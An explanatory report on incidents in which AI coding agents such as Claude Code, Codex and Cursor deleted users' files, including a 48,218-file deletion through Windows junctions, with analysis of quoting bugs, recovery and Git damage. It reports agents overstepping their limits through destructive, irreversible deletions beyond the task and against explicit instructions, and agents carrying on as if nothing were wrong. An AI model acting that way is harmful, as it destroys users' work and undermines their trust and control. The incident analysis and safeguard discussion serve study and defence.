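A correctly quoted command can still delete the wrong folder if it contains a variable whose value isn't what the agent expects. OpenAI gave this explanation in July 2026 for deletions by Codex with the model GPT-5.6. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux said the company had looked into a handful of reports and found that the deletions most commonly happened when Codex ran in Full Access mode without a sandbox or automatic review. The model tried to redefine `HOME` to set up a temporary folder, and then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

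`HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. On Linux and macOS it holds the path of the user's home folder, where programs look for their settings. Developers sometimes point it at an empty folder so that a test can't touch the real settings. The danger comes when they clean up afterwards, as in this example:

```sh
HOME=/tmp/test-home ./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
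```

The first line changes `HOME` only for `run-tests`. On the second line, `HOME` has its old value again, so `rm -rf`, the Linux command for a recursive delete, removes the real home folder and leaves `/tmp/test-home` in place. Much the same happens if an agent sets `HOME` in one shell and cleans up in another, because the change disappears when the first shell closes. Sottiaux didn't publish the commands, so these are only two ways the mistake could have happened.

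The general cause is well attested because OpenAI admitted it, but few details are available. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare and promised a full post-mortem. The deletions are weak evidence about Windows, since *Будьте осторожны*, an article on the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, places them on macOS and Linux. Windows normally stores the path of the user's folder in `USERPROFILE` rather than `HOME`, but Git Bash sets `HOME` as well, so the same mistake is possible there. One Windows user in the *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* thread blamed GPT-5.6 for the loss of 1.5 TB but did not describe the command.

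Git Bash also writes `C:\Users` as `/c/Users`, which seems to have confused an agent in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a developer who had asked the model for a backup. The agent apparently mistook `/c/Users/` for a backup it had created in the wrong place, and ran `rm -rf` on the developer's profile folder to remove it. The shell executed the command as written. The article is based on a Reddit post, and its explanation of the agent's mistake is its own inference.

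### A nested shell that lost its argument

On 19 July 2026 Claude Code deleted part of the archive of the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, India. Udaya Kumar P L, who directs its project to document old stone inscriptions, had asked the agent to clear an application's cache. The application ran in Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL2), which runs Linux in a small virtual machine on a Windows computer. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* gives the full command, which in simplified form is:

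```sh
find app/tmp -name "*ache*" -exec sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/*" _ {} \;
```

This command uses one shell to start another, and the mistake lies in which of them fills in `$1`:

1. `find` searches for folders with "ache" in their names, such as `cache`. For each one it starts a second shell with `sh -c` and passes it the folder's path as `$1`, meaning the first argument.
2. The `rm` command is in double quotation marks. A Linux shell replaces variables inside double quotation marks before it runs the command, so the first shell filled in `$1` before `find` had even started. The first shell had no such argument and put in nothing.
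3. The second shell therefore received `rm -rf ""/*`, which means the same as `rm -rf /*`.
4. It expanded `/*` into a list of all the folders at the top of the Linux file system. `rm` normally refuses to delete `/` itself, but this check doesn't cover a list of the folders inside it.

Single quotes around the `rm` command would have kept `$1` unchanged until the second shell filled it in. Unlike in the Cursor cases, the backslashes worked as intended here.

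One of the top-level folders was `/mnt`, where WSL2 makes the Windows drives available as `/mnt/c` and `/mnt/d`, so the deletion destroyed files on both drives. It ran for about four minutes. The agent noticed and tried to stop it, but Claude Code's safety classifier blocked two of its attempts, and Udaya finally shut down WSL2 by hand. The society lost roughly 15% of its archival records, including the only known photographs of some heritage sites.

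The CyberSec Guru relies on Udaya's report on GitHub, so Udaya is the only original witness. The command supports the report, because any Linux shell would handle its quotation marks as described. The article less convincingly attributes the damage to elevated rights. The full command started the second shell with `sudo -u www-data`, which switches to the web server's account. That account usually has fewer rights than an administrator, and `rm` can't raise them. A likelier explanation is that WSL2 by default lets every Linux account write to the Windows drives with the rights of the Windows user who started WSL2.

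### Why users recovered so little

When someone deletes a file in File Explorer, Windows usually moves it to the Recycle Bin, where the user can restore it. The commands in these cases, `rmdir /s /q` and `rm -rf`, bypass the Recycle Bin, as Cursor's staff point out for `rmdir /s /q` in *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*.

Permissions offer little protection because, as Zhong and colleagues describe, an agent runs commands with the privileges of the user who started it. It can therefore delete anything that user can, including nearly all of the user's own files on a personal computer. The May deletion was worse because Cursor was running as Administrator on a production server. According to *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, the deletion destroyed websites and private encryption keys, damaged the database services,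 and removed so much of Cursor that it would no longer open.

The deletions are also too fast for anyone to interrupt. An agent typically sees a command's output only after the command has finished. The July deletion in Cursor had removed about 210,000 files and folders by that point. With `/q`, `rmdir` prints messages only about files it couldn't delete, so its output can look like a harmless failure to clean up.

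Recovery software can sometimes restore deleted files, but this is much harder on solid-state drives. NTFS records each file's name and the location of its contents in a Master File Table. When Windows deletes a file, it marks the table entry and the disk space as free. On a hard disk, the old contents stay until new data overwrites them. On a solid-state drive, Windows also sends a TRIM command that lists the blocks no longer in use. The drive can then erase those blocks in the background so that later writes are faster.

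After TRIM, recovery software may still find a file's name and size in the table but get only zeros when it reads the contents. Aleksey_Nm found many such empty entries. At the Mythic Society, two recovery programs listed the file names but couldn't restore the data, even though the deletion had lasted only four minutes. Cursor's staff also warned that after a recursive delete on a solid-state drive, undelete tools mostly return files without their contents.

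One Codex user tried four recovery programs, and every recovered file was corrupt except for some `.json` and `.txt` files (*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*). Those files may have survived because NTFS stores the contents of very small files inside the Master File Table, where TRIM doesn't reach them. The user doesn't say what kind of drive it was.

### How often agents delete the wrong files

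Forum reports can't show how common these deletions are, because people post about losing 200 GB but not about an agent deleting the right folder. The numbers of agents running on Windows and on other systems are also unknown.

The largest study of such reports, by Zhong and colleagues, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from GitHub. It left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Codex for 61. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work. The reports comprise 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 descriptions of weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

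Of the 207 incidents and attacks, 39% involved deletion and 44% involved overwriting or otherwise damaging files. In 42%, the harm extended beyond the project folder. Where the report showed whether the user could recover the data, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases.

Errors like those in this section, such as malformed quoting, count as incorrect tool use, which was a cause in only 27 of the study's 290 reports. The model pursued the wrong goal in 76, for example by deleting files it was supposed to archive, and went beyond the scope of the task in 50. Correct quoting would therefore prevent only a small share of the reported harm. But these figures are shares of published complaints, not rates per task or per user. The study also doesn't break the harm down by operating system,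 and its examples include a Mac user whose entire home folder Claude Code deleted.

In an experiment, researchers can count the tasks as well as the failures. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents on repairing and maintaining computer infrastructure. Its reviewers had action logs for 515 trials across 18 configurations and flagged 27 risky actions, three of which were destructive file operations. In one, an agent deleted a database server's live data as a shortcut during a repair. Three in 515, or about 0.6%, isn't a reliable rate because the reviewers may not have checked every action, so an unflagged trial may still have contained a deletion.

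In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), 51.3% of the harms involved deleting, wiping or truncating data. This figure is high partly because the benchmark consists of 150 cases chosen for having led agents into harmful behaviour. The benchmark therefore describes the kinds of harm agents cause, not how often they cause harm in normal use.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests for deletions more directly, by comparing the files in a repository before and after an agent's run. It flags the run if any original file has disappeared without a request to delete it. It wouldn't count files lost elsewhere on the computer, so an agent could delete every file outside the repository and still pass.

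## How the cleanup script deleted the original files, September 2026

The developer was using Claude Code to repair a set of programs that analyse historical stock-options data. According to 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив*, the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, work on the copies, test the changes and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the mirror, the developer's test copy of the project. During that task, a cleanup script that the agent had written deleted 48,218 original files.

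### From refreshing the mirror to deleting it

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains that the mirror let the developer apply and test fixes without interfering with the live files. But the mirror was only partly a copy, because it contained 614 directory junctions that led to live files. Neither InternetUA nor Antipov explains who created the junctions or why. A program probably created them, perhaps the one that built the mirror, because it's unlikely that anyone typed 614 `mklink` commands. They may have been meant to save space, since years of options prices can take up a lot of it.

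Even editing was unsafe in part of the mirror, because a change to a file behind a junction would have changed the original. The press accounts don't mention whether any of the ten earlier tasks edited such a file.

Antipov gives the fullest account of the last task:

1. The developer asked Claude Code to update the mirror.
2. The agent found that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place.
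3. It wrote a replacement script to delete the old mirror.
4. The script entered the junctions and deleted live files as well as the mirror's own. The run took 103 seconds.
5. After the script had finished, the agent sent the developer a message asking them to stop and read, and admitting: "I broke something."

Switching from refreshing the mirror to deleting it created the danger. A refresh can copy newer files over older ones and leave everything else alone, but deleting a whole mirror requires a recursive delete, which must handle every junction correctly. Antipov doesn't report why the existing script failed or how it treated junctions. If that script had a way to avoid them, the replacement lacked it. The ten successful tasks were weak evidence that the deletion was safe, since none of them is known to have involved deleting a folder that contained junctions.

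Deleting the old mirror didn't in itself break the developer's instruction, because the mirror was a test copy and the task was to rebuild it. The agent had a reasonable goal, but its script reached files outside the folder it was supposed to delete. This differs from the 76 reports in Zhong and colleagues' collection in which the model pursued the wrong goal.

Some of the coverage makes the agent's reaction sound more useful than it was. According to Antipov, there was nothing left to interrupt, but 24 Канал's introduction describes the assistant as stopping work and confessing, which could suggest that it cut the deletion short. Fadilpašić's (2026) headline for *'I broke something'* adds that the agent apologised, but the words quoted in the other articles contain only the admission and don't explain how the agent discovered the damage.

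### What the figures show

The script's log counted 55,550 deleted files. Antipov reports that 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror, which leaves the 48,218 that the developer identified as live files:

55,550 − 7,332 = 48,218

Live files therefore made up 86.8% of the total, or between six and seven for every file the script was meant to delete. The two Ukrainian articles round the mirror's share to 7,300, which would leave 48,250 live files instead of the 48,218 given by Antipov's exact figure.

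The published figures add up, but this doesn't independently confirm the loss. Antipov calls the 48,218 files "the remaining" ones, so the developer may have calculated that number by the same subtraction. If so, it is only as accurate as the log and the count of the mirror's own files.

A log can overcount deleted files if junctions overlap. If one junction leads to `C:\project` and another to `C:\project\prices`, each price file has two paths in the mirror. A script that lists every path first and counts the list will count each price file twice, while a script that deletes files as it finds them will count each one once, because the file is gone before the script reaches its second path. Antipov describes the log as a count of deleted files, which makes double counting less likely, but the articles don't show how the script kept count.

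The number of junctions does not show how many live folders lost files. InternetUA's introduction refers to data deleted from 614 of the user's folders, which would be right only if every junction led to a different folder and none of those folders had subfolders. The script deleted an average of about 79 live files per junction, but the files could have been spread very unevenly. The script also reached `.git`, the folder that holds the project's Git repository, so at least one junction must have led into that folder or to a folder containing it.

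The script deleted an average of 539 files a second, which left the developer little chance to intervene. If it deleted live files at a steady rate, about 4,700 of them would have been lost even if the developer had stopped it after ten seconds. The July deletion in Cursor, which used `rmdir /s`, was roughly ten times as fast. The slower September rate is consistent with a script that deleted and logged files one at a time, although the two computers may have differed too much for a useful comparison.

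### A small mirror with two junctions

The press accounts describe what the script did but don't reproduce its code. A much smaller mirror is enough to show the mechanism:

```
C:\mirror
    config.json
    prices       junction to C:\project\prices   (5 files)
    results      junction to C:\project\results  (4 files)
    run.py
    tests
        test_prices.py
```

This mirror has three files of its own: `config.json`, `run.py` and `test_prices.py`. The other nine files that a program can open through it are live files in `C:\project`. A simple cleanup script might use this procedure, given here in pseudocode:

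```
clean(folder):
    for each entry in folder:
        if entry is a folder:
            clean(entry)
        otherwise:
            delete entry
            add 1 to the count
```

The procedure calls itself whenever it meets a folder, which is how it works down through the levels. When it starts on `C:\mirror`, the following happens:

1. It deletes `config.json`. The count is 1.
2. It reaches `prices`. The junction passes the test for a folder, so the procedure goes in and deletes all five live files. The count is 6.
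3. It does the same with `results` and deletes four more live files. The count is 10.
4. It deletes `run.py`. The count is 11.
5. It enters `tests`, an ordinary folder, and deletes `test_prices.py`. The count is 12.

The script finishes without an error. The mirror now contains an empty `tests` folder and two working junctions, each leading to a live folder with nothing in it.

A safer version checks for links before it checks for folders:

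```
clean(folder):
    for each entry in folder:
        if entry is a junction or a symbolic link:
            remove the link
        otherwise, if entry is a folder:
            clean(entry)
            remove the empty folder
        otherwise:
            delete entry
            add 1 to the count
```

The order of the two checks matters because a junction passes both. If the script checked for a folder first, it would enter the junction and never reach the link check.

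| Entry in `C:\mirror` | Simple script | Script that checks for links first |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | Deletes 1 file | Deletes 1 file |
| `prices` (junction) | Deletes 5 live files | Removes the link |
| `results` (junction) | Deletes 4 live files | Removes the link |
| `run.py` | Deletes 1 file | Deletes 1 file |
| `tests` | Deletes 1 file | Deletes 1 file, then the folder |
| **Total** | **12 files, 9 of them live** | **3 files and 2 links** |

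In this example, three quarters of the files the simple script deletes are live. The proportion depends on how many files are behind the junctions.

### Why every path looked right

The simple script starts in `C:\mirror` and only ever moves down from there. Every path that it builds therefore begins with `C:\mirror\`, including the paths of the nine live files. Someone who wanted to enforce the instruction to leave the originals alone might add this check:

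```
before deleting a file:
    if its path does not begin with "C:\mirror\":
        stop with an error
```

All twelve files pass, because the check compares only text. To protect the live files, the script has to resolve each path first:

```
before deleting a file:
    location = the path after following every link in it
    if location does not begin with "C:\mirror\":
        stop with an error
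```

The two checks give different answers for any file behind a junction:

| Path in the script | Actual location | Check on the path | Check on the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| `C:\mirror\run.py` | `C:\mirror\run.py` | Allows deletion | Allows deletion |
| `C:\mirror\tests\test_prices.py` | `C:\mirror\tests\test_prices.py` | Allows deletion | Allows deletion |
| `C:\mirror\prices\2024.csv` | `C:\project\prices\2024.csv` | Allows deletion | Stops |
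| `C:\mirror\results\summary.csv` | `C:\project\results\summary.csv` | Allows deletion | Stops |

The location check needs the final backslash in `C:\mirror\`, because without it the check would also accept a neighbouring folder such as `C:\mirror-old`. If `C:\mirror` itself lies behind a junction, the script has to compare each file's location with the mirror's actual location, or it won't delete anything.

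It is unclear from the press accounts whether Claude Code's script checked its paths at all. But the example explains how the script could appear to do what the developer asked. Its starting folder was the mirror, and any file name it printed in the usual way would have begun with the mirror's name. A person reviewing the script before it ran would have seen a request to delete the old mirror, as the task required. To spot the problem, they would have needed to know about the junctions and check how the script handled them.

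The number of files was a better clue than their names. Someone who knew that the small mirror had three files of its own would notice a plan to delete twelve. In September, the equivalent figures were 7,332 and 55,550. This comparison works only if the expected number comes from a count that doesn't follow junctions. If the same faulty search counts the files beforehand, it will also return twelve, and the deletion will appear correct.

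### Why the junctions stayed in place

According to the developer's analysis, as Antipov relays it, the script deleted the contents of the folders the junctions pointed to, rather than the junctions themselves.

The junctions survived, so if the developer's analysis is right, the script probably did not use `rmdir /s`, Python's `shutil.rmtree` or the `os.walk` example in Python's documentation, all of which would have removed them. It probably searched the folders with its own code, or with a listing command that enters junctions, and then deleted the files one by one.

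The simplest explanation is that the script deleted only files, like the first procedure above. It would then have left all the folders behind, including the junctions. The agent could have planned to remove the empty folders afterwards, or to reuse them when it rebuilt the mirror.

Another possibility is that the script did check for junctions, but too late:

```
items = everything below C:\mirror, at every level, deepest first
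for each item in items:
    if item is a junction or a symbolic link:
        skip it
    otherwise:
        delete item
```

On the small mirror, this script skips `prices` and `results` but still deletes all twelve files. The search goes through the junctions and adds the live files to the list before the check runs. The junction `prices` has a reparse point, but the file `2024.csv` behind it doesn't, so the check correctly finds that the file isn't a link, and the script deletes it. Python's `os.walk` can produce a list like this, and the listing command in the older Windows PowerShell probably can too.

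The two scripts would leave different remains:

| | Script that deletes only files | Script that lists everything, then skips links |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions in the mirror | Stay | Stay |
| Ordinary folders in the mirror | Stay, without their files | Go, unless they contain a junction |
| Subfolders of the live folders | Stay, without their files | Go, unless they contain a junction |

Knowing which ordinary folders survived on the developer's disk would have distinguished between these explanations, but the articles don't report it. Other explanations are possible too. For example, the script could also have deleted the files and then failed to remove the folders.

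The surviving junctions don't show whether Claude Code overlooked the junctions or included a safeguard that failed. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the AI failed to recognise the junctions as links and treated them as actual folders. That describes a script that deletes only files and has no link check. But the junctions would also have survived if the script had listed everything and then skipped the links. In that case, Claude Code accounted for junctions but put the check in the wrong place.

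### How reliable the account is

Almost everything known about the deletion comes from one person. The 24 Канал and SC Media UK articles both credit TechRadar, and InternetUA reprinted an article from the Ukrainian site zn.ua that also credits TechRadar. Because these reports share a source, their agreement does little to confirm the account.

Antipov's article is more useful for checking the reporting. It appeared on 26 September, a day before Fadilpašić's, and links directly to the Reddit post. It also includes details missing from the Ukrainian articles, such as the replacement script and the exact count of mirror files. It gives the same main figures, so a journalist is unlikely to have miscopied them, but every article would have repeated any mistake in the developer's own analysis.

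The analysis is harder to check because the post is no longer on Reddit. TechRadar was already describing it as deleted on 25 September. InternetUA guesses that it was probably removed because it included a photograph of a screen, which would mean the removal was not a retraction. Both Ukrainian articles mention more than 1,400 replies in five days. If they took that figure from Fadilpašić's article of 27 September, the developer posted on or around 22 September. The files may have been deleted earlier.

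The table separates the developer's claims from what the known behaviour of Windows suggests:

| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
| Claude Code was to change only copies | Developer's report, relayed by 24 Канал and InternetUA |
| The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror, so the agent wrote another | Developer's report, relayed by Antipov |
| The mirror contained 614 junctions | Developer's report, relayed by Antipov and both Ukrainian articles |
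| The script deleted 55,550 files | Script's log, as the developer reported it |
| 48,218 of them were live files | Developer's classification |
| The junctions stayed in place | Developer's analysis, relayed by Antipov |
| A program created the junctions | Inference from their number |
| The script deleted files one at a time | Inference from the file count and the surviving junctions |
| The script checked for links too late, or not at all | Inference from the pattern of deletion |

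Antipov and the Ukrainian articles don't name the programming language or the Claude model, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The developer had access to the log and the damaged computer, and so was in a good position to count the files. The developer also admitted to having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. This admission modestly supports the account, because people who invent a story to make a tool look bad don't usually volunteer their own mistakes, but it doesn't verify any of the figures.

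The mechanism is easier to accept than the exact numbers. Several ordinary tools have deleted files through junctions, and anyone with a Windows computer can reproduce the effect in a test folder. At least one earlier case involving Claude Code has also been reported. cc-safe-setup, a page promoting a set of safety scripts for Claude Code, lists GitHub report 36339, in which a junction connected a project subfolder to the user's home folder. Claude followed it and deleted the entire user directory. This may be the same incident as the one with pnpm in Zhong and colleagues' collection, so they shouldn't be counted as separate cases without a closer check.

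*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, attributes the deletion to a script that couldn't correctly recognise certain symbolic links on Windows. Antipov, 24 Канал and SC Media UK all identify the links as junctions, and the French article is probably using "symbolic links" loosely to cover both types. Junctions also explain the deletion better, since a script built on `os.walk`, for example, would by default have left the files behind 614 symbolic links intact.

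## What was lost from the Git repository

On 28 September 2026 SC Media UK reported that the deletion had also corrupted the project's Git object database and made its file history unrecoverable. Git records successive versions of a project's files, and its object database stores the files' contents and history. Like most of the coverage, the article relied on TechRadar, probably Fadilpašić's piece of the day before, which in turn relied on the developer's post. No one other than the developer is known to have examined the repository.

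InternetUA reports that the Git index survived but the stored file contents and the history did not. The index is the file in which Git lists tracked file names and the identifiers of their stored contents, so Git could still list thousands of file names but couldn't restore the files. This is consistent with SC Media UK's "corrupted", because a Git object database with missing objects is corrupt even if the remaining objects are undamaged.

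### How Git stores a project

Git's *Git Objects*, a chapter of its online handbook, describes the object database as a simple store of keys and values. Git takes some content, saves it and returns a key for retrieving it later. The key is a hash, a 40-character identifier calculated from the content and a short header, so the same content always gets the same identifier. Three types of object make up a project's history:

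- A blob holds the contents of one file, but not its name.
- A tree holds the listing of one folder, with the name and identifier of each file and subfolder.
- A commit records a version of the whole project. It holds the identifier of the top-level tree, the identifier of the previous commit, the author, the time and a message.

Git first saves each object as a separate compressed file in `.git/objects`, called a loose object. It later combines many loose objects into a pack, a larger file in `.git/objects/pack`, and normally removes the loose versions. Deleting a single pack can therefore destroy years of history.

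Git finds the newest commit on a branch such as `main` through a reference, which is usually a small text file in `.git/refs` containing that commit's identifier. Git then follows identifiers from that commit back to older commits, and down through trees to blobs.

Git also keeps a separate index. When a developer runs `git add`, Git saves the file's contents as a blob and writes the file's name and the blob's identifier, but not the contents, into the index. `git commit` then turns the index into trees and a new commit.

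### A three-file repository without its objects

The handbook builds a small repository that shows what happens when only the index survives. After three commits, the index lists three files, shown here with shortened identifiers:

| File | Identifier | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `bak/test.txt` | `83baae` | `version 1` |
| `new.txt` | `fa49b0` | `new file` |
| `test.txt` | `1f7a7a` | `version 2` |

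The history consists of nine objects: three blobs, three trees and three commits. Suppose someone deletes `test.txt` by accident and asks Git to restore it:

1. Git looks up `test.txt` in the index and finds the identifier `1f7a7a`.
2. It opens the matching object, which is in the subfolder `.git/objects/1f`.
3. It decompresses the object and writes `version 2` to a new `test.txt`.

If a script has deleted every file in `.git/objects`, the first step still works, but the second fails because the object is gone. Git can use the identifier to confirm that a recovered file is the right one, but it can't reconstruct the file's contents from the identifier.

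| Command | What it needs | Result without the objects |
|---|---|---|
| `git ls-files --stage` | The index | Lists all three names and identifiers |
| `git restore test.txt` | The index and a blob | Fails |
| `git log` | A reference and the commits | Fails |
| `git show 1f7a7a` | A blob | Fails |

The reported damage fits this pattern, but with thousands of names instead of three. It is less clear whether every object was lost. 24 Канал describes the stored contents and history as completely gone, while Antipov writes only that the script damaged the local history. If even one large pack had survived, Git might still have been able to read much of the project from it.

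The articles don't give the exact number of names in the index, only "thousands", so it is unclear how many of the 48,218 deleted live files Git tracked. If the index listed far fewer names than that, many of the deleted files were never tracked or were Git's own object files.

### Why the index may have survived

One possible explanation is that the script never reached the original index. Junctions lead only to folders, so the mirror might have contained an ordinary `.git` folder that held copies of the top-level files, including the index, and junctions to the subfolders. The developer did not report this, and it is inferred from how junctions work.

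somelamecode's outline of the `.git` folder shows which parts are files and which are folders. The table applies the inference to them, and adds the `logs` folder, where Git keeps a record of earlier branch positions:

| Item in `.git` | Type | What it holds | Expected fate of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| `objects` | Folder | Blobs, trees and commits | Emptied through a junction |
| `refs` | Folder | References | Emptied through a junction |
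| `logs` | Folder | Earlier branch positions | Emptied through a junction |
| `index` | File | Names and identifiers of tracked files | Survives |
| `HEAD` | File | Name of the current branch | Survives |
| `config` | File | Settings for this repository | Survives |

The cleanup script would have deleted the mirror's copy of `index` and left the original alone. In `objects`, it would have followed the junction and deleted the only copy of the project's history.

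The way Git recognises a repository gives this explanation some support. The folder must contain a valid `HEAD` file and folders called `objects` and `refs`. If Git really did list thousands of names after the deletion, `HEAD` had probably survived along with `index`, and the two folders still existed, even if they were empty. The explanation predicts this, although the developer or the agent could have repaired part of `.git` before running the command.

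Another explanation is that a program had the index open. Windows often refuses to delete a file that is in use, and code editors with Git support read the index frequently. A script that ignored such errors would have skipped the index. But an open file explains the survival of `HEAD` less well, because programs usually read that tiny file and close it at once. A list of the other files left in `.git` would help decide between the explanations, because if the mirror held copies, an original `config` file should also have survived.

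Git normally marks object files as read-only, and many ordinary delete functions on Windows fail to delete read-only files. Since the objects were deleted, the script probably used an option that overrides this protection, or removed the read-only mark first. Developers often add such an option to cleanup scripts because `.git` folders are awkward to delete without it.

### Why local commits gave no protection

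If a developer damages or deletes a committed file, Git can restore the committed version from its object database. This works only while the database is intact, and by default it sits inside the project folder, on the same disk and under the same user account as the files it protects.

The cleanup script treated `.git/objects` like any other folder. Making more commits would not have protected the work, because Git would have stored them all in that folder. Extra branches would not have helped either, since a branch is only a reference to commits stored there. Nor would Git's worktrees, which let a developer check out several branches in separate folders but share one object database.

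A separate clone, a full copy of the repository with its own object database, would have survived unless the script could reach it too. Even a clone on the same disk can survive this kind of deletion. Git may save space in a local clone by hard-linking to the original object files, but the clone keeps its objects when a script deletes the originals. A clone on the same disk is still lost if the disk fails or an agent deletes the whole drive, as in the Cursor cases.

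A clone on another computer or on a hosting service such as GitHub is safer, because a script that deletes local files can't reach it through a junction. A developer sends new commits to it with `git push`. After the September deletion, an up-to-date remote repository would still have had every pushed commit, with its trees and blobs, and the developer could have downloaded the project and its history again.

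It would not have preserved everything:

| State of the file or change before the deletion | Available from the remote repository? |
|---|---|
| Committed and pushed | Yes |
| Committed but not pushed | No |
| Added to the index but not committed | No |
| Edited but not added | Only the last pushed version |
| Never tracked by Git | No |

The last row could matter a great deal for this project because developers often tell Git to ignore large data files, and GitHub rejects ordinary files over 100 MB. If the historical options prices were outside Git, pushing every commit would have saved the analysis programs but not the data. The developer would have needed a backup of the prices outside Git or a way to download them again.

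The developer said only that there was no *up-to-date* remote copy, so an older one may have existed. If it did, the developer would have lost only the work done since the last push rather than the entire history.

### What Git's own tools can repair

Git has several commands for diagnosing and repairing a damaged repository, but none can recreate contents that no longer exist anywhere.

`git fsck` identifies missing objects. According to Git's manual page, the command checks that objects are valid and properly connected. Unless the user names particular objects, it starts from the index, the references and the reflogs (Git's records of earlier branch positions). In the three-file example, it could report all three blobs as missing because the surviving index contains their identifiers.

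The `git fsck` report would still understate the damage. In the example, only the second commit recorded the identifier of its tree, `0155eb`. With that commit gone, `git fsck` can't detect that the tree ever existed. In a real project with years of history, the same problem would leave most old versions of files out of the report, so a short list of missing objects doesn't mean the loss was small.

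According to Git's newer manual page, the command also has options for finding objects that exist but that no reference leads to. These help when someone has deleted a branch and left its commits behind. The September deletion caused the opposite problem, because the index still contained identifiers for objects that no longer existed.

Fetching from another clone can restore the missing objects. The clone can be on any computer, because identical content has the same identifier everywhere. However, `git fetch` normally skips commits that the local repository appears to have, so if references survived but their objects didn't, it may not download the missing objects. Recent versions of Git offer `git fetch --refetch`, which downloads everything again. It is usually simpler to make a fresh clone in a new folder and leave the damaged repository untouched until the rescue is finished.

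If the developer copies the fresh clone's objects into a spare copy of the damaged repository and runs `git fsck` there, any blobs listed in the old index that are still missing are files or changes that never reached the remote. The developer can then look for that work elsewhere.

Without another clone, surviving copies of individual files can restore some blobs, because a blob's identifier depends on the file's contents. *Secrets Revealed*, a chapter on Git's internals, shows that adding a file containing the word "sweet" and a line break always produces a blob whose identifier begins with `aa8237`, whatever the file is called. Similarly, adding a copy of `new.txt` from an email attachment would produce the blob `fa49b0` again, and the surviving index could use it at once. The contents must match exactly, since one changed character gives a different identifier.

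`git add` may not recreate a missing blob even if the original file is still in the project folder. To save time, Git compares the file's size and timestamps with those in the index. If they match, Git treats the file as unchanged and doesn't store it again, even though the stored copy is gone. Running `git hash-object -w` on the file avoids this by reading it and writing the blob directly. Moving the old index to a safe place and adding the files to a new one also works.

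The developer can re-add the files that still exist and commit them to start a new history, but this doesn't restore the old commits, with their dates, messages and earlier versions of each file. They could also commit files recovered by other means, such as undelete programs.

The reflog can't restore the lost commits. It records the identifiers of the commits a branch previously pointed to, so a user who resets a branch to the wrong commit can point it back at the right one, provided that commit is still in the object database. In September the reflog could at best have supplied the identifiers and short descriptions of the lost commits. A push doesn't copy the reflog to the remote repository, and if the inference about the mirror is right, the script deleted the local copy with the rest of `.git/logs`.

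An earlier problem that probably involved Claude was much easier to repair than the September deletion because the Git objects survived. In *claude code ate my repo*, spikelab describes finding that Git no longer tracked 876 files, which contained 181,122 lines in total. Only seven files remained in the repository's current version. But the missing files were still on the disk and the commit history was intact, so an earlier commit could supply the lost list of tracked files. In the September deletion, Git still had the list but had lost the files' contents.

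## Blame, recovery and safeguards since the deletion

The developer's Reddit post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, and most of them reportedly blamed the developer for keeping no up-to-date copy on another machine. InternetUA relied on a bot that summarises Reddit discussions, which reported that the community had harshly criticised the developer for ignoring basic development practices. The bot didn't publish a count, so it's unclear how many people disagreed. The subtitle of Fadilpašić's article, "A classic case of FAFO, Reddit agrees", gives the same impression (FAFO is slang for courting trouble and finding it).

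### The dispute over blame

The case against the developer is that they let an agent work next to the only current copy of the project, which a failed disk or a stolen laptop would also have destroyed. Users on Reddit recommended Git, with regular pushes to a remote repository such as GitHub. SC Media UK reports the same criticism, along with advice to use version control before letting AI work on production code. The developer already had version control, but only a remote copy would have changed the outcome.

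The headline of TechRadar's first report quotes more sweeping advice not to let programs run commands on your machine. Following it would rule out coding agents, which compile and test code by running commands.

On 27 September, the blog post *When an AI agent gets filesystem access* (claudenews, 2026) took the other side. It accepted that the developer needed remote version control and may have been too trusting, but argued that many developers wouldn't think of junctions unless junctions had already caused them trouble. It said Claude Code should make it harder to enter links during a recursive operation, ask for clearer confirmation before destructive ones, and refuse to touch folders that resolve outside the workspace unless the user has allowed it.

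The history of junctions supports this. The person who handled Apache Ant's junction bug had never heard of junctions, and Python's developers left the fault in `rmtree` for years. The developer in September had also asked only for the mirror to be updated. The agent decided to delete it and wrote the code. It could have found all 614 junctions with a short search before deleting anything.

The agent bears most of the responsibility for the deletion, because the developer had told it to leave the originals alone and its script deleted them. The missing backup made the loss hard to reverse but didn't cause it. This judgement could change depending on who created the junctions, which is unknown. If the developer had deliberately filled the mirror with junctions and not mentioned them, the instruction to work only on copies was misleading. If Claude Code had created them in an earlier task,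 its share of the blame would be larger.

Anthropic had reason to know about the hazard. According to its Git worktree documentation as of November 2026, when Claude Code removes a worktree on Windows that contains a junction or symbolic link to a folder, it deletes only the link and leaves files outside the worktree in place. The documentation doesn't date this behaviour, so the protection may be newer than the September deletion. It also applies only to Claude Code's built-in worktree removal. It doesn't cover a cleanup script that the model writes for some other folder, much as the fix to Python's `rmtree` doesn't protect a hand-written tree walk.

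Applying claudenews's request to every script would be harder. Claude Code can resolve a path before its own editing tools touch a file, but when it starts a script, it can check only the command, not the thousands of separate deletions that follow. Stopping those deletions requires a sandbox or another limit that the operating system enforces.

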